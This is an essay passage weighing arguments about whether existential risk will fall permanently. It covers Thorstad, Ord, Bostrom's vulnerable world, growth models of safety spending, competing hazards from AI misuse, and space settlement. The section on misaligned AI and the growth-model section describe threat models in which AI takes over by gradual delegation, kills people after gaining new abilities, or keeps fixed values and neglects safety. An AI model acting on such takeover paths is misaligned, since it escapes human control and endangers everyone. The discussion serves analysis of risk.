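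A steep and lasting fall in risk is therefore necessary only if the value of a century rises slowly or only a little. Thorstad gives reasons to expect that. In most rich countries, women have for decades had too few children to keep the population constant, and demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100 and then decline. He cites a projection by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if nothing ever threatens the species.

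Thirty billion lives are roughly three centuries' worth at today's numbers. The future would then be worth about 3*v* however safe it became, and a 10% cut in a 20% risk could be worth no more than 0.06*v*. For the cut to be worth more, birth rates would also have to recover. But few people would be confident in a projection of birth rates over two thousand years. As Thorstad himself notes, the projection would not apply to digital minds, which would matter here if they are possible and their lives have value.

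Between these extremes, how low the risk has to be depends on the pace of growth. The philosopher Christian Tarsney compares two ways of spending a million dollars. One is certain to buy 10,000 years of healthy life, and the other slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years, after which it settles the galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light. On Tarsney's figures, the second is better if the later risk of extinction is below about 1.3% a century. Thorstad thinks settlers would stay on each planet for about a thousand years before it became crowded enough for many of them to leave. This would make the expansion twenty times slower, and the later risk would have to be below about 0.15% a century. That is still a far easier target than one in a million, though Tarsney tests only whether the second option beats a good health programme.

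### The risk over all time and the risk this century

Some famous calculations of the value of the future don't include a risk per century. Nick Bostrom (2013) imagines one billion people living on Earth for another billion years, which would allow for 10^16 lives. He concludes that lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. The arithmetic is right, since 10^16 times 10^−8 is 10^8.

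Thorstad objects that the percentage point is a reduction in cumulative risk over the whole billion years, and that nobody alive today controls that risk. People can affect this century's risk and perhaps that of the next few. But Bostrom's future would require a risk of one or two in a million per century, about 100,000 times lower than the 15% to 20% that many longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future) expect for this century. Reducing the cumulative risk by one percentage point would therefore require an enormous reduction in each century's risk.

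When Thorstad's paper appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord replied in the comments. He agreed about how low risk must fall, but said Bostrom's intervention only has to get humanity past a present danger. The later fall may happen for other reasons, and Bostrom's argument requires only a small chance that it will. Ord thinks such low risks are possible, since the nautilus, a shellfish, and its relatives have been around for some 500 million years.

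Ord is right that the time-of-perils formula doesn't require the same people to cut this century's risk and to make later centuries safe. But his reply also confirms Thorstad's point that much of the value depends on the chance that risk will fall. How small that chance can be is a separate question, and the nautilus is weak evidence on it because nautiluses have never been able to build weapons.

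The difference also matters in practice. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie (2017) estimated the value of a $250 billion programme that would reduce the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1%. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. If the biological risk were 2% a century, the programme would save a year of life for about 13 cents. Thorstad recalculated the cost with a total risk of 20% a century. The last two rows below apply his time-of-perils model to the same programme.

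| Assumption | Cost of a year of life |
|---|---|
| A million years if no biological disaster happens | $0.13 |
| 20% total risk in every century, biological risk cut in all of them | $50 |
| The same, biological risk cut in this century only | $250 |
| 20% total risk for two centuries, then 1% | $15 |
| 20% total risk for two centuries, then 0.1% | $1.60 |

The best global health charities provide a year of life for $100. At $250 the programme would be worse than these charities, and at $1.60 it would be about sixty times better. With the lowest estimates of biological risk that Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered, the cost in the third row would be about $3 million. Deciding whether to fund the programme for its effect on future generations therefore requires estimates of both the present risk from biology and the later risk from all sources.

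Ord thinks it is reasonable to assume that humanity will last as long as a typical species, and more contentious to assume that the risk stays high. If it did stay high, he says, the benefit of avoiding near-term risk would go from "overwhelming" to "just 'large'". He points out that he had already written in *The Precipice* that high risk per century lowers the value of reducing it. He and Thorstad therefore agree about most of the mathematics but disagree about how likely it is that risk will fall for good. Thorstad's position on this has shifted from calling the time-of-perils hypothesis "probably false" in 2022 to concluding only, in the later article, that the arguments for it are inconclusive.

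Bentham's Bulldog disputes the size of the correction. If there is only a 10% chance that humanity could ever reach a state of almost no risk, and only a 10% chance of surviving everything else until then, the value of preventing a catastrophe falls by a factor of 100. But if the future might contain 10^52 people, dividing by 100 still leaves 10^50. This argument works only if the starting number is credible, and it relies on that number being so large that almost no correction could matter. In the version of *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* published in *Ethics*, Thorstad (2024) still holds that the corrections may be large enough to threaten the case for prevention.

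### Who would keep the risk low?

A lasting fall needs more than one careful generation. Thorstad imagines that humanity aims for a risk of one in a million per century, but one generation runs a risk of one in ten. About 100,000 later generations would each have to run no risk to make up for it. Each generation would bear the whole burden of its own restraint but only a tiny part of the loss if it failed, and none could punish its descendants for giving up. Ord, who praised this part of Thorstad's paper, suggests in *The Precipice* that humanity could adopt a constitution that commits each generation to a shrinking share of a limited budget of risk.

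Fear might make such restraint harder. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) studies how the risk of extinction affects people's patience. Economists have long attributed part of our impatience to the chance that we will die before we can enjoy what we have saved. For any given year, Growiec and Prettner separate the chance *m* that an individual dies from the chance *M* that the whole species dies out. A selfish person treats the two alike and multiplies the value of anything a year away by (1 − M)(1 − m).

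Somebody who cares about their descendants as much as themselves can ignore *m* if each person who dies is replaced by a child, because the family will still be there to enjoy the savings. They still multiply the value of next year's benefits by 1 − *M*, where *M* is the chance of extinction, because extinction would kill the children too.

If people came to believe that *M* was 1% a year instead of 0.1%, a benefit fifty years away would be worth about 60% of its full value to them instead of 95%. They would have less reason to build a sea wall, or anything else whose benefits come slowly. Growiec and Prettner infer that a greater danger of extinction weakens the incentive to invest in preventing it. This would make it harder for a society in danger to become safer.

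The argument works best for slow investments that leave the risk of extinction unchanged. Growiec and Prettner's model contains no decision about prevention, and a project that lowers this year's hazard brings its benefit this year, when impatience hardly matters. In Thorstad's simple model, a higher risk does not reduce the value of cutting it by a given proportion. Growiec and Prettner partly recognise this. They make an exception for measures that people believe will succeed, because that belief would lower the risk people expect and restore their patience.

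The effect may also be small compared with other sources of impatience. Growiec and Prettner cite an average discount rate of about 33% a year in experiments with individuals, and economists commonly use about 5% for whole economies. Raising *M* from 0.1% to 1% would increase a 5% rate to about 6%. Nobody has tested whether people who read alarming forecasts about AI save less. If they do, the effect would be worst where the thesis most needs support, in centuries of public restraint whose benefits come much later.

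### What prevention is worth to people alive now

None of this affects the most ordinary reason to prevent a catastrophe, which is that it would kill people alive today. Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley have argued that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes for this reason alone. Their calculation uses the cost-benefit tests governments already apply to other dangers and doesn't depend on any view about the far future.

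With eight billion people alive, a total extinction risk of 1% over the ten-year window means 80 million expected deaths. A programme that removed a tenth of the risk would save eight million lives in expectation. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. By that strict standard, the programme would be worth up to $40 billion. Governments often value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars. At $50,000 a year, and forty more years for the average person, the programme would be worth $16 trillion.

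The case doesn't depend on extinction risk either. Righetti's central figures for lone attackers with a good AI coach imply about 26,000 deaths a year on average. Removing a tenth of that danger for ten years would save 26,000 lives, worth $130 million at the price per life saved by bed nets and about $52 billion at the government's price per life.

This argument is stronger when the risk is high, because halving a 20% risk saves ten times as many people now alive as halving a 2% risk. The dangers of later centuries hardly affect the result, because today's people will be dead by then. Even if the total risk were 20% a century, somebody with forty years left would lose only about 4% of those years on average.

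Thorstad accepts that such cases may exist. He writes that some efforts to reduce existential risk may be cost-effective enough to be justified by their benefits to people alive today, and that his argument does little to challenge these. He says that reducing existential risk could turn out to be "quite valuable". He disputes the claim that it is astronomically more valuable than fighting poverty or disease, when the person making the claim also believes that risk is high and has no good reason to expect a steep and lasting fall. His argument does not show that the risk is low, or that a government would waste money by preparing for an engineered pandemic.

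In the simple model, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth 100 billion years of life, of which people alive today would live about six billion. With two perilous centuries and a residual risk of 0.1%, the same cut is worth 16 trillion years. So Ord is right that the value is closer to the benefit for people now alive if the risk stays high, but most of it would still go to future people.

The argument from people alive today and the far-future argument can also recommend different things. An underground shelter might let 10,000 people survive a pandemic that killed everybody else, and then rebuild. For people alive today, it would save about one life in 800,000, which would hardly justify a large budget. But if the future after the pandemic were long and safe, the shelter would save nearly all the value at stake in the far-future argument. Better hospitals would save a great many people in the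 attacks that seem most likely, but nearly all of those attacks would leave humanity's long-term prospects about where they were.

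## Would the end of the misuse window end the wider danger?

Closing the misuse window would leave the other existential dangers in place, and how long humanity then lasts depends on their combined hazard.

Statisticians call this a problem of competing hazards. Any of several things could cause the same outcome, and once one does, the others no longer can. Someone cured of cancer at sixty may still die of a heart attack at eighty. When the separate hazards are small, the total hazard is almost exactly their sum.

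### A ten-year window with other risks behind it

Suppose that misuse carries a 0.2% yearly risk of existential catastrophe for ten years and none afterwards, while everything else carries 0.05% a year indefinitely. Both figures are illustrative. The misuse figure is high compared with the 2022 tournament, where biosecurity experts put extinction from engineered pathogens at 1% by 2100, or about 0.013% a year. The figure for everything else is low, since Ord's estimates for all risks except engineered pandemics come to about 0.15% a year, three times as much.

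During the window the total hazard is 0.25% a year, and misuse makes up four fifths of it. When the window closes, the hazard drops to 0.05% a year. The average wait for a catastrophe with a constant hazard *h* is 1/*h* years, so humanity could still expect only about 2,000 more years, even though the drop would feel like the end of a time of perils.

Suppose a programme removes a tenth of the window's risk. The window carries about 2% in total, so the programme raises the chance of survival by 0.2 percentage points. With an expected future of 2,000 years, that adds about four years of expected human survival. Removing all of the window's risk would add about forty years. If all other risk fell to 0.001% a year once the window closed, the expected future would be 100,000 years and the same programme would add about 200 years.

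Permanently cutting the background risk by a tenth, from 0.05% to 0.045% a year, would lengthen the expected future by more than 200 years. That is over fifty times the gain from removing a tenth of the window's risk, although the cut would have to last for thousands of years to produce the full gain.

### The rival hazard from misaligned AI

An AI that pursues its own goals is the largest danger on Ord's list. Amodei calls such dangers "autonomy risks" and lists them separately from misuse, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI*. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, model catastrophes in which an AI takes over. They leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, and point out that the total risk from AI must therefore be greater than the risk they analyse.

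The two dangers probably start at different times. Misuse requires an AI that can help a person do harm, while a takeover requires one that can act against people and win, which is harder, so misuse seems likely to come first. Nobody knows how much later the danger of a takeover would begin. Growiec and Prettner list forecasts, ranging from 2027 to 2047, for the arrival of "transformative AI", which could do every economically valuable task better than people. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI "more capable than everyone" might be only one or two years away, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). If the misuse window ran from 2028 to 2038, the hazard from misaligned AI could begin as early as the year before it opened or as late as nine years after it closed.

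If one hazard rises while the other falls, the total may not dip at all. These yearly figures are invented to show how that could happen:

| Year | Misuse | Misaligned AI | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20% | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.25% |
| 5 | 0.15% | 0.08% | 0.03% | 0.26% |
| 10 | 0.08% | 0.15% | 0.03% | 0.26% |
| 15 | 0.02% | 0.20% | 0.03% | 0.25% |
| 20 | 0 | 0.20% | 0.03% | 0.23% |

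Someone who tracked only misuse would see complete success here, even though humanity would be about as likely to come to an end in year 20 as in year 1.

A lot then depends on whether the danger from misaligned AI lasts. If it is mainly a transition risk, those who get through are free of it. A risk like that reduces the value of surviving the misuse window in proportion, whereas a lasting hazard puts a ceiling on it:

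| What follows the misuse window | Expected future | Value of removing a tenth of the window's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% a year for good | 2,000 years | 4 years |
| 0.001% a year for good | 100,000 years | 200 years |
| A single 10% risk, then 0.001% a year | 90,000 years | 180 years |
| A single 50% risk, then 0.001% a year | 50,000 years | 100 years |

Even a one-time 50% chance of human extinction weakens the argument for prevention much less than a permanent background risk of one in two thousand a year.

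Growiec and Prettner describe ways in which the danger could last. A powerful misaligned AI might kill everyone immediately, or it might do so much later, after it learned something new or gained a new ability. A random event might also set off a risk that had been building up unnoticed. If a catastrophe could be delayed in these ways, years without one after such an AI arrived would be weak evidence of safety.

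Growiec and Prettner also describe a way that efforts to close the misuse window could increase the risk of an AI takeover. They think AI may take over without rebelling, because people hand it decisions to save time and money, and those who refuse are outcompeted. Defenders against AI-assisted attacks face the same pressure. If an attacker can turn a patch into an exploit in hours and a manager needs a week to approve the fix, the obvious remedy is to let software install it without approval. Growiec and Prettner expect a takeover to be irreversible because they expect AI capabilities to keep growing much faster than human ones. A hospital that lets software install patches without approval is very far from that point and can still reverse its decision. The concern is the combined effect of many such decisions, including some made by armies.

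### A new window every fifty years

The misuse window may also be one of a series. The windows opened by successive AI models could merge into a single long window, as in the two-date model, and successive technologies could open separate windows over a much longer time.

Suppose a new technology opens a window every 50 years, and each window carries a 5% total risk of existential catastrophe. The long-run hazard is then about 0.1% a year, and the expected time before a catastrophe is about 1,000 years. The chance of getting through the next 1,000 years, which would include twenty windows, is 36%, and the chance of getting through 10,000 years is about 1 in 29,000.

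In this world, making the present window completely safe would be worth 0.05 × 1,000, or 50 years. That equals the interval between windows, for the same reason that removing all of one century's risk in Thorstad's simple model is worth one century. Every window could close on schedule, and each generation could survive its own time of perils, but the strong form of the hypothesis would still be false.

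The interval between windows matters as much as the risk in each one. If AI sped up research so much that a new window opened every ten years, each with the same 5% risk, the expected future would shrink to 200 years.

*High risk, low reward* gives a general reason to take such a series seriously. Pessimists think risk is high now because technology has given people unprecedented means of destruction. Thorstad argues that future technology will probably be far more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will be higher in the future unless people also learn to manage it.

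### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed in their effects). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and people cannot uninvent a technology.

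He illustrates this with nuclear weapons. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. The physicists who discovered fission could not have known this in advance. If a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, one angry student could have destroyed a city, and no government could have confiscated all the world's glass.

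Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they leave what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what is strongly forbidden, the world cannot reliably solve its gravest problems of cooperation, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

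Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Humanity could recover from such an event, so the hypothesis could be true even if no invention ever threatened extinction. He mentions a stricter version limited to existential catastrophe, but most of his paper concerns the broader one.

AI-assisted terrorism fits what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes too easy for small groups. Righetti's figures help show why ease matters. He estimated that people without a science degree would make only 0.01 attempts a year for every million of them who could make and release a virus. If everybody on Earth could do so, that rate would mean about 80 attempts a year.

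Bostrom doubts that changing people's motives would help much. He guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would lower Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%. He thinks a new weapon that lets an ordinary person kill a million people is about as likely to let them kill ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everybody. In many of those cases, forty attackers would be as dangerous as eighty. Today, by contrast, attacks rarely succeed, so halving the number of people who try would roughly halve the risk.

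His other types do not require unusual malice. One is a technology that rewards whichever power strikes first. Another gives millions of ordinary people a reason to do something slightly harmful, and the combined effect is ruinous. An experiment could also have a disastrous hidden flaw. Defences built against terrorists would do little about any of these.

Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson was more doubtful that the world is becoming more vulnerable.

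The hypothesis is also neither necessary nor sufficient for the fifty-year series. It could be true because of a single black ball that nobody will draw for ten thousand years, and even if it were false, people could still draw two grey balls a century, each with a 5% chance of ending everything. The value of surviving the present window depends more on the rate of new dangers than on whether the urn contains a black ball.

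We have very few historical examples from which to estimate that rate. Nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and capable AI all arrived within about eighty years, which makes an interval of fifty years look reasonable or even long. The 5% is harder to support. Bostrom cites a study that put the chance of avoiding nuclear war between the superpowers during the Cold War below 50%, and prominent scholars who think the chance of war was always very low. If war had been 50% likely, and one such war in ten would have been an existential catastrophe, the Cold War would have carried a 5% risk of existential catastrophe. Both of those assumptions are very debatable.

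Windows can also reopen. Bostrom describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing, and says the world becomes permanently vulnerable if no protection is possible. By the mid-1960s each superpower could strike back after a surprise attack, mostly because it had submarines that the other side supposedly could not find. Strategists thought this made a first strike much less tempting. But a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet later said that for a time the Americans knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were. Bostrom adds that better sensors, drones and AI now threaten to undermine deterrence again, especially for countries with small arsenals. So AI could open a new misuse window and also reopen the nuclear one, which dates from the 1950s.

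### Defences with dangers of their own

Some ways of closing a window would add to the remaining risk. For example, full protection from asteroids would require the ability to deflect a large one, but Thorstad notes that Ord and other pessimists oppose research into deflection. The technology would probably have military and mining uses, and those would be more likely to send an asteroid towards Earth than away from it.

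Surveillance is the most worrying example for misuse. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI scans the recordings for signs of an attack, and officers step in when it finds them. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. He also thinks it might have to be in place before the danger appears, since somebody could publish a method of mass destruction online and leave governments only hours or days to react.

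Whoever controls the surveillance system could use it to stay in power forever. Suppose that surveillance cut the total misuse risk over the ten-year window from 2% to 0.5%, but that each year brought a 0.1% chance that a ruler would take over the system and entrench a permanent tyranny. After about fifteen years, the added risk of tyranny would cancel the 1.5-percentage-point reduction in misuse risk. If governments dismantled the system when the window closed, it would have added only about one point of risk and would have been worth having. If they kept it for a century, the risk of tyranny would add up to nearly 10%, almost five times the misuse risk the system was meant to remove.

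So it matters whether a defence can be switched off again. Bostrom accepts that even a system kept on standby would be "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone can see the data, but says it is unclear whether this would work in practice. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a much worse one begun in a panic. He does not say whether the gain in safety would justify the risk. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts for the sake of argument that such inventions exist but still rejects worldwide state surveillance as a remedy.

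A single dominant power might better handle problems that surveillance cannot solve, such as arms races, because it could forbid the weapons and inspect every country. But Bostrom warns that a world government would be a single point of failure, because if a harmful ideology captured it, the regime might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Stronger state control at home could also make war between states more likely, since the bloodiest wars have depended on the modern state's power to tax, conscript and persuade.

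By Ord's definition, a permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe even if it were very good at preventing extinction. It could keep the risk of extinction at one in a million per century, which would count as an enormous success in a calculation that included only survival. In the time-of-perils model, however, each century under the tyranny would be worth far less, and a long sequence of such centuries could be worth less than a short sequence of free ones.

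Most defences against misuse, such as air filters, masks or a rewritten web browser, carry no such risk because nobody could use them to set up a dictatorship. But they protect against only a limited range of attacks. Surveillance would protect against many more, and a very capable AI that serves its owners might protect against nearly all of them. A defence that can handle more kinds of danger could also do more harm under the wrong control.

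### Will the defences work next time?

The best reply to the fifty-year series is that the risk in each window depends on the windows before it. People might keep their skills in detecting outbreaks, securing software, inspecting laboratories and negotiating in a crisis, and capable AI could speed up every later defence. If so, each window would be safer than the last.

How far this helps depends on how quickly the risk per window falls. The table assumes a window every 50 years, with a 5% risk in the first, and ignores all other dangers:

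| How risky later windows are | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | 10,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5% | 36% | 0.004% | None |
| 5%, then 2.5%, 1.7%, 1.25% and so on | 83% | 74% | None |
| Each a fifth less risky than the last | 78% | 78% | 78% |

Even modest carry-over greatly changes the outlook for the next 10,000 years. Over the very long run, the risk per window has to keep shrinking fast enough, as the yearly hazard did in the earlier examples. If windows kept opening every 50 years, each would have to carry a risk of 0.05%, a hundredth of the first window's, to bring the hazard from windows down to 0.001% a year. The experts in the 2025 survey expected two safeguards against AI-assisted epidemics to remove about nine tenths of the added risk. Later windows would need two successive reductions of that size.

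Progress against one danger sometimes carries over to others. The vaccines against COVID-19 relied on earlier research into a related virus, MERS, and some of the American trials used networks built to test HIV vaccines. In 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer, and in 2016 they extended it to a family of powerful greenhouse gases. They have had much less success with carbon dioxide, which comes from far more of the economy. The treaty banning chemical weapons has inspectors, but the older treaty banning biological weapons has none, although the case for them is at least as strong.

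Bostrom is cautious about relying on carry-over. He recommends several limited measures, such as closer monitoring of laboratories and better detection of outbreaks, but warns that their protection covers only some scenarios and may be temporary. He thinks a general solution would require far stronger policing and global governance. His main historical example is that both superpowers accepted for decades that nuclear war could destroy them, yet managed only limited disarmament.

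Attackers also keep what they learn. An AI that helps a health ministry respond to an unfamiliar virus may help somebody else design the next one. The outcome depends on whether defenders gain more from each round of attack and defense than attackers do. The first few years of AI-assisted hacking and patching won't show whether they will for technologies nobody has invented yet.

Governments could gather better evidence by testing a defence against a danger it was not built for, without warning the people who run it. For example, they could send a harmless sample of something quite different to a laboratory network set up to look for influenza, and time how long it took to raise the alarm. Over decades, analysts could compare how long societies took to respond to successive, unrelated threats. If each response took about as long as the last, the fifty-year series would look much more plausible.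 Analysts could also look at what happens to defences when their budgets come up for renewal after, say, ten years without an attack.

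## What reasons are there to expect existential risk to fall for good?

Getting better at defence with each new danger would help, but few people think this alone could cut total existential risk from about 20% a century to 0.1% or less and keep it there. Those who expect such a fall usually argue that humanity might become wiser, grow so rich that it would rather buy safety than more goods, settle other planets, or build technology, above all AI, that removes most of the dangers together. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad finds the arguments from wisdom, wealth and space inconclusive and sets aside the one from AI.

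### Growing wiser

Sagan blamed the danger on the gap between humanity's power and its wisdom, so the danger should shrink if wisdom catches up. Thorstad objects that neither Sagan nor Ord explains what becoming wise would involve, why it should happen soon, or how it would lower the risk by so much. Bostrom came closer to a mechanism when he imagined an optimist who expects humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century, as prejudice recedes and people get used to thinking about global risks. Thorstad finds this hope reasonable, but he thinks such progress would be modest and familiar, and very unlikely to end the danger by itself.

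Ord's version treats humanity as a single agent that is still young and could acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity. A group can have traits that its members lack. A pension fund, for example, may plan forty years ahead on behalf of workers who can't save for even a month. So humanity might become more patient even if individual people don't.

Thorstad tests this on unity and patience. A government that cares only about its own citizens undervalues the prevention of a global catastrophe, because most of the people it would save live elsewhere. If a country with 5% of the world's population joined a single world actor, the number of people whose safety counted would rise twentyfold. He concludes that unity could make reducing the risk at most about twenty times as important to those in charge, which is far less than the pessimist needs. (He writes that many nations have at least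 5% of the world's people. Only India and China do, and the United States has about 4%, which would make the factor about 24. The correction hardly affects his argument.)

The twentyfold limit applies to how much more governments would care about the risk, and the risk itself might fall by more or less than that. A government that cared twenty times as much might find a cheap measure that removed nearly all of some danger, or might find nothing that worked. Besides enlarging a government's constituency, unity would give countries less reason to build dangerous weapons, since they would no longer fear each other. Even so, Ord guesses that ruling out war between great powers would remove only about a tenth of this century's existential risk.

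Some countries have appointed commissioners or citizens' assemblies to speak for future generations, in part to make governments more patient. Thorstad accepts that such institutions help, especially on climate, but expects voters to reject any government much more patient than they are. He concedes that several virtues together might be enough to make existential risk fall for good, though nobody has worked out how.

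The argument from wisdom therefore includes no estimate of when the risk would fall or by how much. It is particularly weak for misuse, because a few people who have not become wiser are enough to carry out an attack. A wiser majority could still protect itself from them by paying for defences. The argument from wealth is meant to explain why people would pay.

### Growing richer

Poor people often accept dangers that rich people pay to avoid. Some economists think this is why pollution may rise as a country industrialises and fall once it is wealthy. They call the pattern an environmental Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who had suggested a similar rise and fall for inequality. In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed in a solo paper that existential risk follows the same curve. That paper later became a joint one with Trammell.

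In his original model, some people produce consumer goods and others produce safety, which might mean vaccines, inspections or better locks on laboratories. The yearly hazard is:

hazard = d × C^e × H^(−b)

*C* is consumption, *H* is the output of the safety sector, *d* is a constant, and *e* and *b* set how strongly consumption raises the hazard and safety output lowers it. If *e* and *b* are both 1, doubling both consumption and safety output leaves the hazard unchanged. In that case, halving the hazard while consumption doubles requires four times as much safety output.

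A rich society has two reasons to make that effort. Extra consumption adds less to people's lives than it used to, and extinction would destroy more wellbeing because those lives have improved. Suppose we measure consumption, C, in multiples of the level at which life is barely worth living, and count a year's wellbeing as 1 − 1/C. If a society at twice that level gives up a tenth of its consumption for a year, it loses 11% of the year's wellbeing, while a society at twenty times the level loses 0.6%. If each society values its future as much as fifty years at its current wellbeing, the poorer one should accept the sacrifice to remove a 0.22% risk of extinction, and the richer one should accept it to remove a 0.012% risk.

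Aschenbrenner proved that, under a range of conditions, a society that divided its resources optimally would eventually drive existential risk exponentially towards zero. He warned that catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and safety research soon runs into diminishing returns. Clancy thinks the data are consistent with the general prediction that societies give safety more weight as they grow richer.

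Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the time-of-perils hypothesis, but he objects that pessimists attribute most of the risk to technology such as machine learning and DNA synthesis, not to consumption. People could still invent a worse pathogen even if the world stopped getting richer.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since rebuilt the model with technology as the driver, and they believe the new version withstands Thorstad's criticism. Their hazard is d × A^a × x^b, where *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy. People spend the rest on safety or forgo it by banning dangerous ways of producing things. If people change nothing, every advance in technology raises the hazard. They begin to hold back when safety becomes worth more to them than the goods they give up.

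Their simulation begins around 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They chose its settings so that the hazard is about 0.1% a year today. The hazard keeps rising for about 25 years, peaks at somewhat under 0.2%, and then falls for ever. In the simulation, humanity has about a 65% chance, from today onward, of never suffering a human-made existential catastrophe. A chance like that of lasting indefinitely would easily support the astronomical value thesis. The 65% figure illustrates the model and is not a forecast, since it depends on the settings they chose.

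The speed of the fall depends largely on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number written γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If it is above 1, each doubling adds less than the last, and wellbeing approaches a ceiling. With their other settings unchanged, their formula for the long run gives these rates:

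| γ | Yearly fall in the hazard | Time to fall to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.1% | 4,800 years |
| 1.5 (their setting) | 0.4% | 1,150 years |
| 2 | 0.7% | 690 years |

If γ is 1 or less, the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t or settles at a constant level, so humanity has no chance of lasting survival. Many estimates of γ are above 1, as the argument requires. But even with the paper's own setting, the hazard would take over a thousand years to fall from its peak to about 0.1% a century. Survival is likely in the simulation because the peak is low.

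### Whether safety is for sale, and who would buy it

This result depends largely on Trammell and Aschenbrenner's assumption that a society could always lower the hazard by freezing its consumption and spending all further growth on safety. If that were false, they reason, a catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero, so the speed of growth would make no difference. That is a good reason to ignore the case in a paper about the effects of growth, but not when asking whether risk will fall at all.

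Thorstad gives reasons to doubt it. Adding workers often can't make people safe with existing technology, and new safety technology may carry risks of its own, as in his example of asteroid deflection. The risk from misuse is more likely to fall, because air filters, DNA screening and patched software already exist and a richer world could afford far more of them. Nobody knows whether money could buy comparable protection against a misaligned AI or a technology not yet invented.

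Thorstad's other worry is that real societies won't choose the best policy. Safety from extinction is a global public good, so every country would rather let others pay for it, and elected politicians have little reason to spend money on benefits that arrive long after they leave office. One contributor to a 2019 forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, raised a further difficulty. Countries build dangerous weapons because they are afraid of being conquered, and they may stay afraid however rich they become. (The comment appears to be by Carl Shulman, who is optimistic about the risk for other reasons.)

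Spending on safety is hard to measure. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk, which is less than it spends on ice cream. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the effort, because it leaves out consumption lost to regulation and spending on smaller disasters that also protects against larger ones. They add that there was apparently no such effort three hundred years ago, because people had hardly conceived of humanity destroying itself.

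They agree that policy may be far from optimal. If governments counted only a twentieth of the value of survival, as a country with 5% of the world's people would if it ignored everybody else, serious spending on safety would start about a century later, by a rough calculation with the settings of their simulation. The hazard would peak at around 1.5% a year instead of under 0.2%, and the chance of lasting survival would drop from 65% to about 2%. The hazard would still rise and then fall, but humanity would probably die out before most of the fall.

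Thorstad may underrate unity when he treats a twentyfold gain as too small. It is too small if concern about the risk is the only thing that changes. But if growing wealth is also lowering the hazard, a twentyfold gain in how seriously governments take survival could decide whether they act in time. The arguments from wisdom and wealth are stronger together, but the combined argument needs both to hold.

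Growiec and Prettner use Aschenbrenner's original formula to show how growth could have the opposite effect. In one scenario, AI has taken over the economy and initially wants what is good for people. Growth then has slow-building side effects, such as pollution, easier access to bioweapons, or psychological harm from living in a world where people no longer decide anything. An AI that could revise its goals would notice these dangers and spend on safety, as people would. But if its values had been fixed before anyone knew that growth was dangerous, it might spend nothing. The safety term would then disappear from the formula, the hazard would rise with consumption, and extinction would be certain in the long run.

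They also try milder assumptions, including one in which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the hazard. If the annual hazard starts at zero and rises by 0.01 percentage points with each doubling, and consumption grows by 25% a year, humanity would have an even chance of lasting about 200 years. They think a fully automated economy might approach growth of 20% to 30% a year. In both their model and Aschenbrenner's, wealth lowers the risk only if whoever controls it spends some of it on safety.

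### Settling other planets

Sagan thought every surviving civilisation would have to spread into space to stay alive, and Elon Musk gives the same reason for wanting to settle Mars. An asteroid that wiped out everyone on Earth would leave settlers on Mars unharmed. Thorstad replies that such disasters are a tiny part of existential risk. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from natural causes at one in 10,000 over the next century, and from climate change at one in 1,000. If space settlement removed both, his estimate of the total risk would still be very nearly one in six.

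Most of Ord's estimate of total existential risk comes from engineered pandemics and misaligned AI. Thorstad doubts that a machine able to control all life on Earth would find itself "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists", and he thinks people who had killed everyone on Earth with a pathogen could probably send it to Mars too. Settlements around other stars would be safer, because nothing travels faster than light and they might have years of warning. But he thinks they are many millennia away, which is too late to make the time of perils short.

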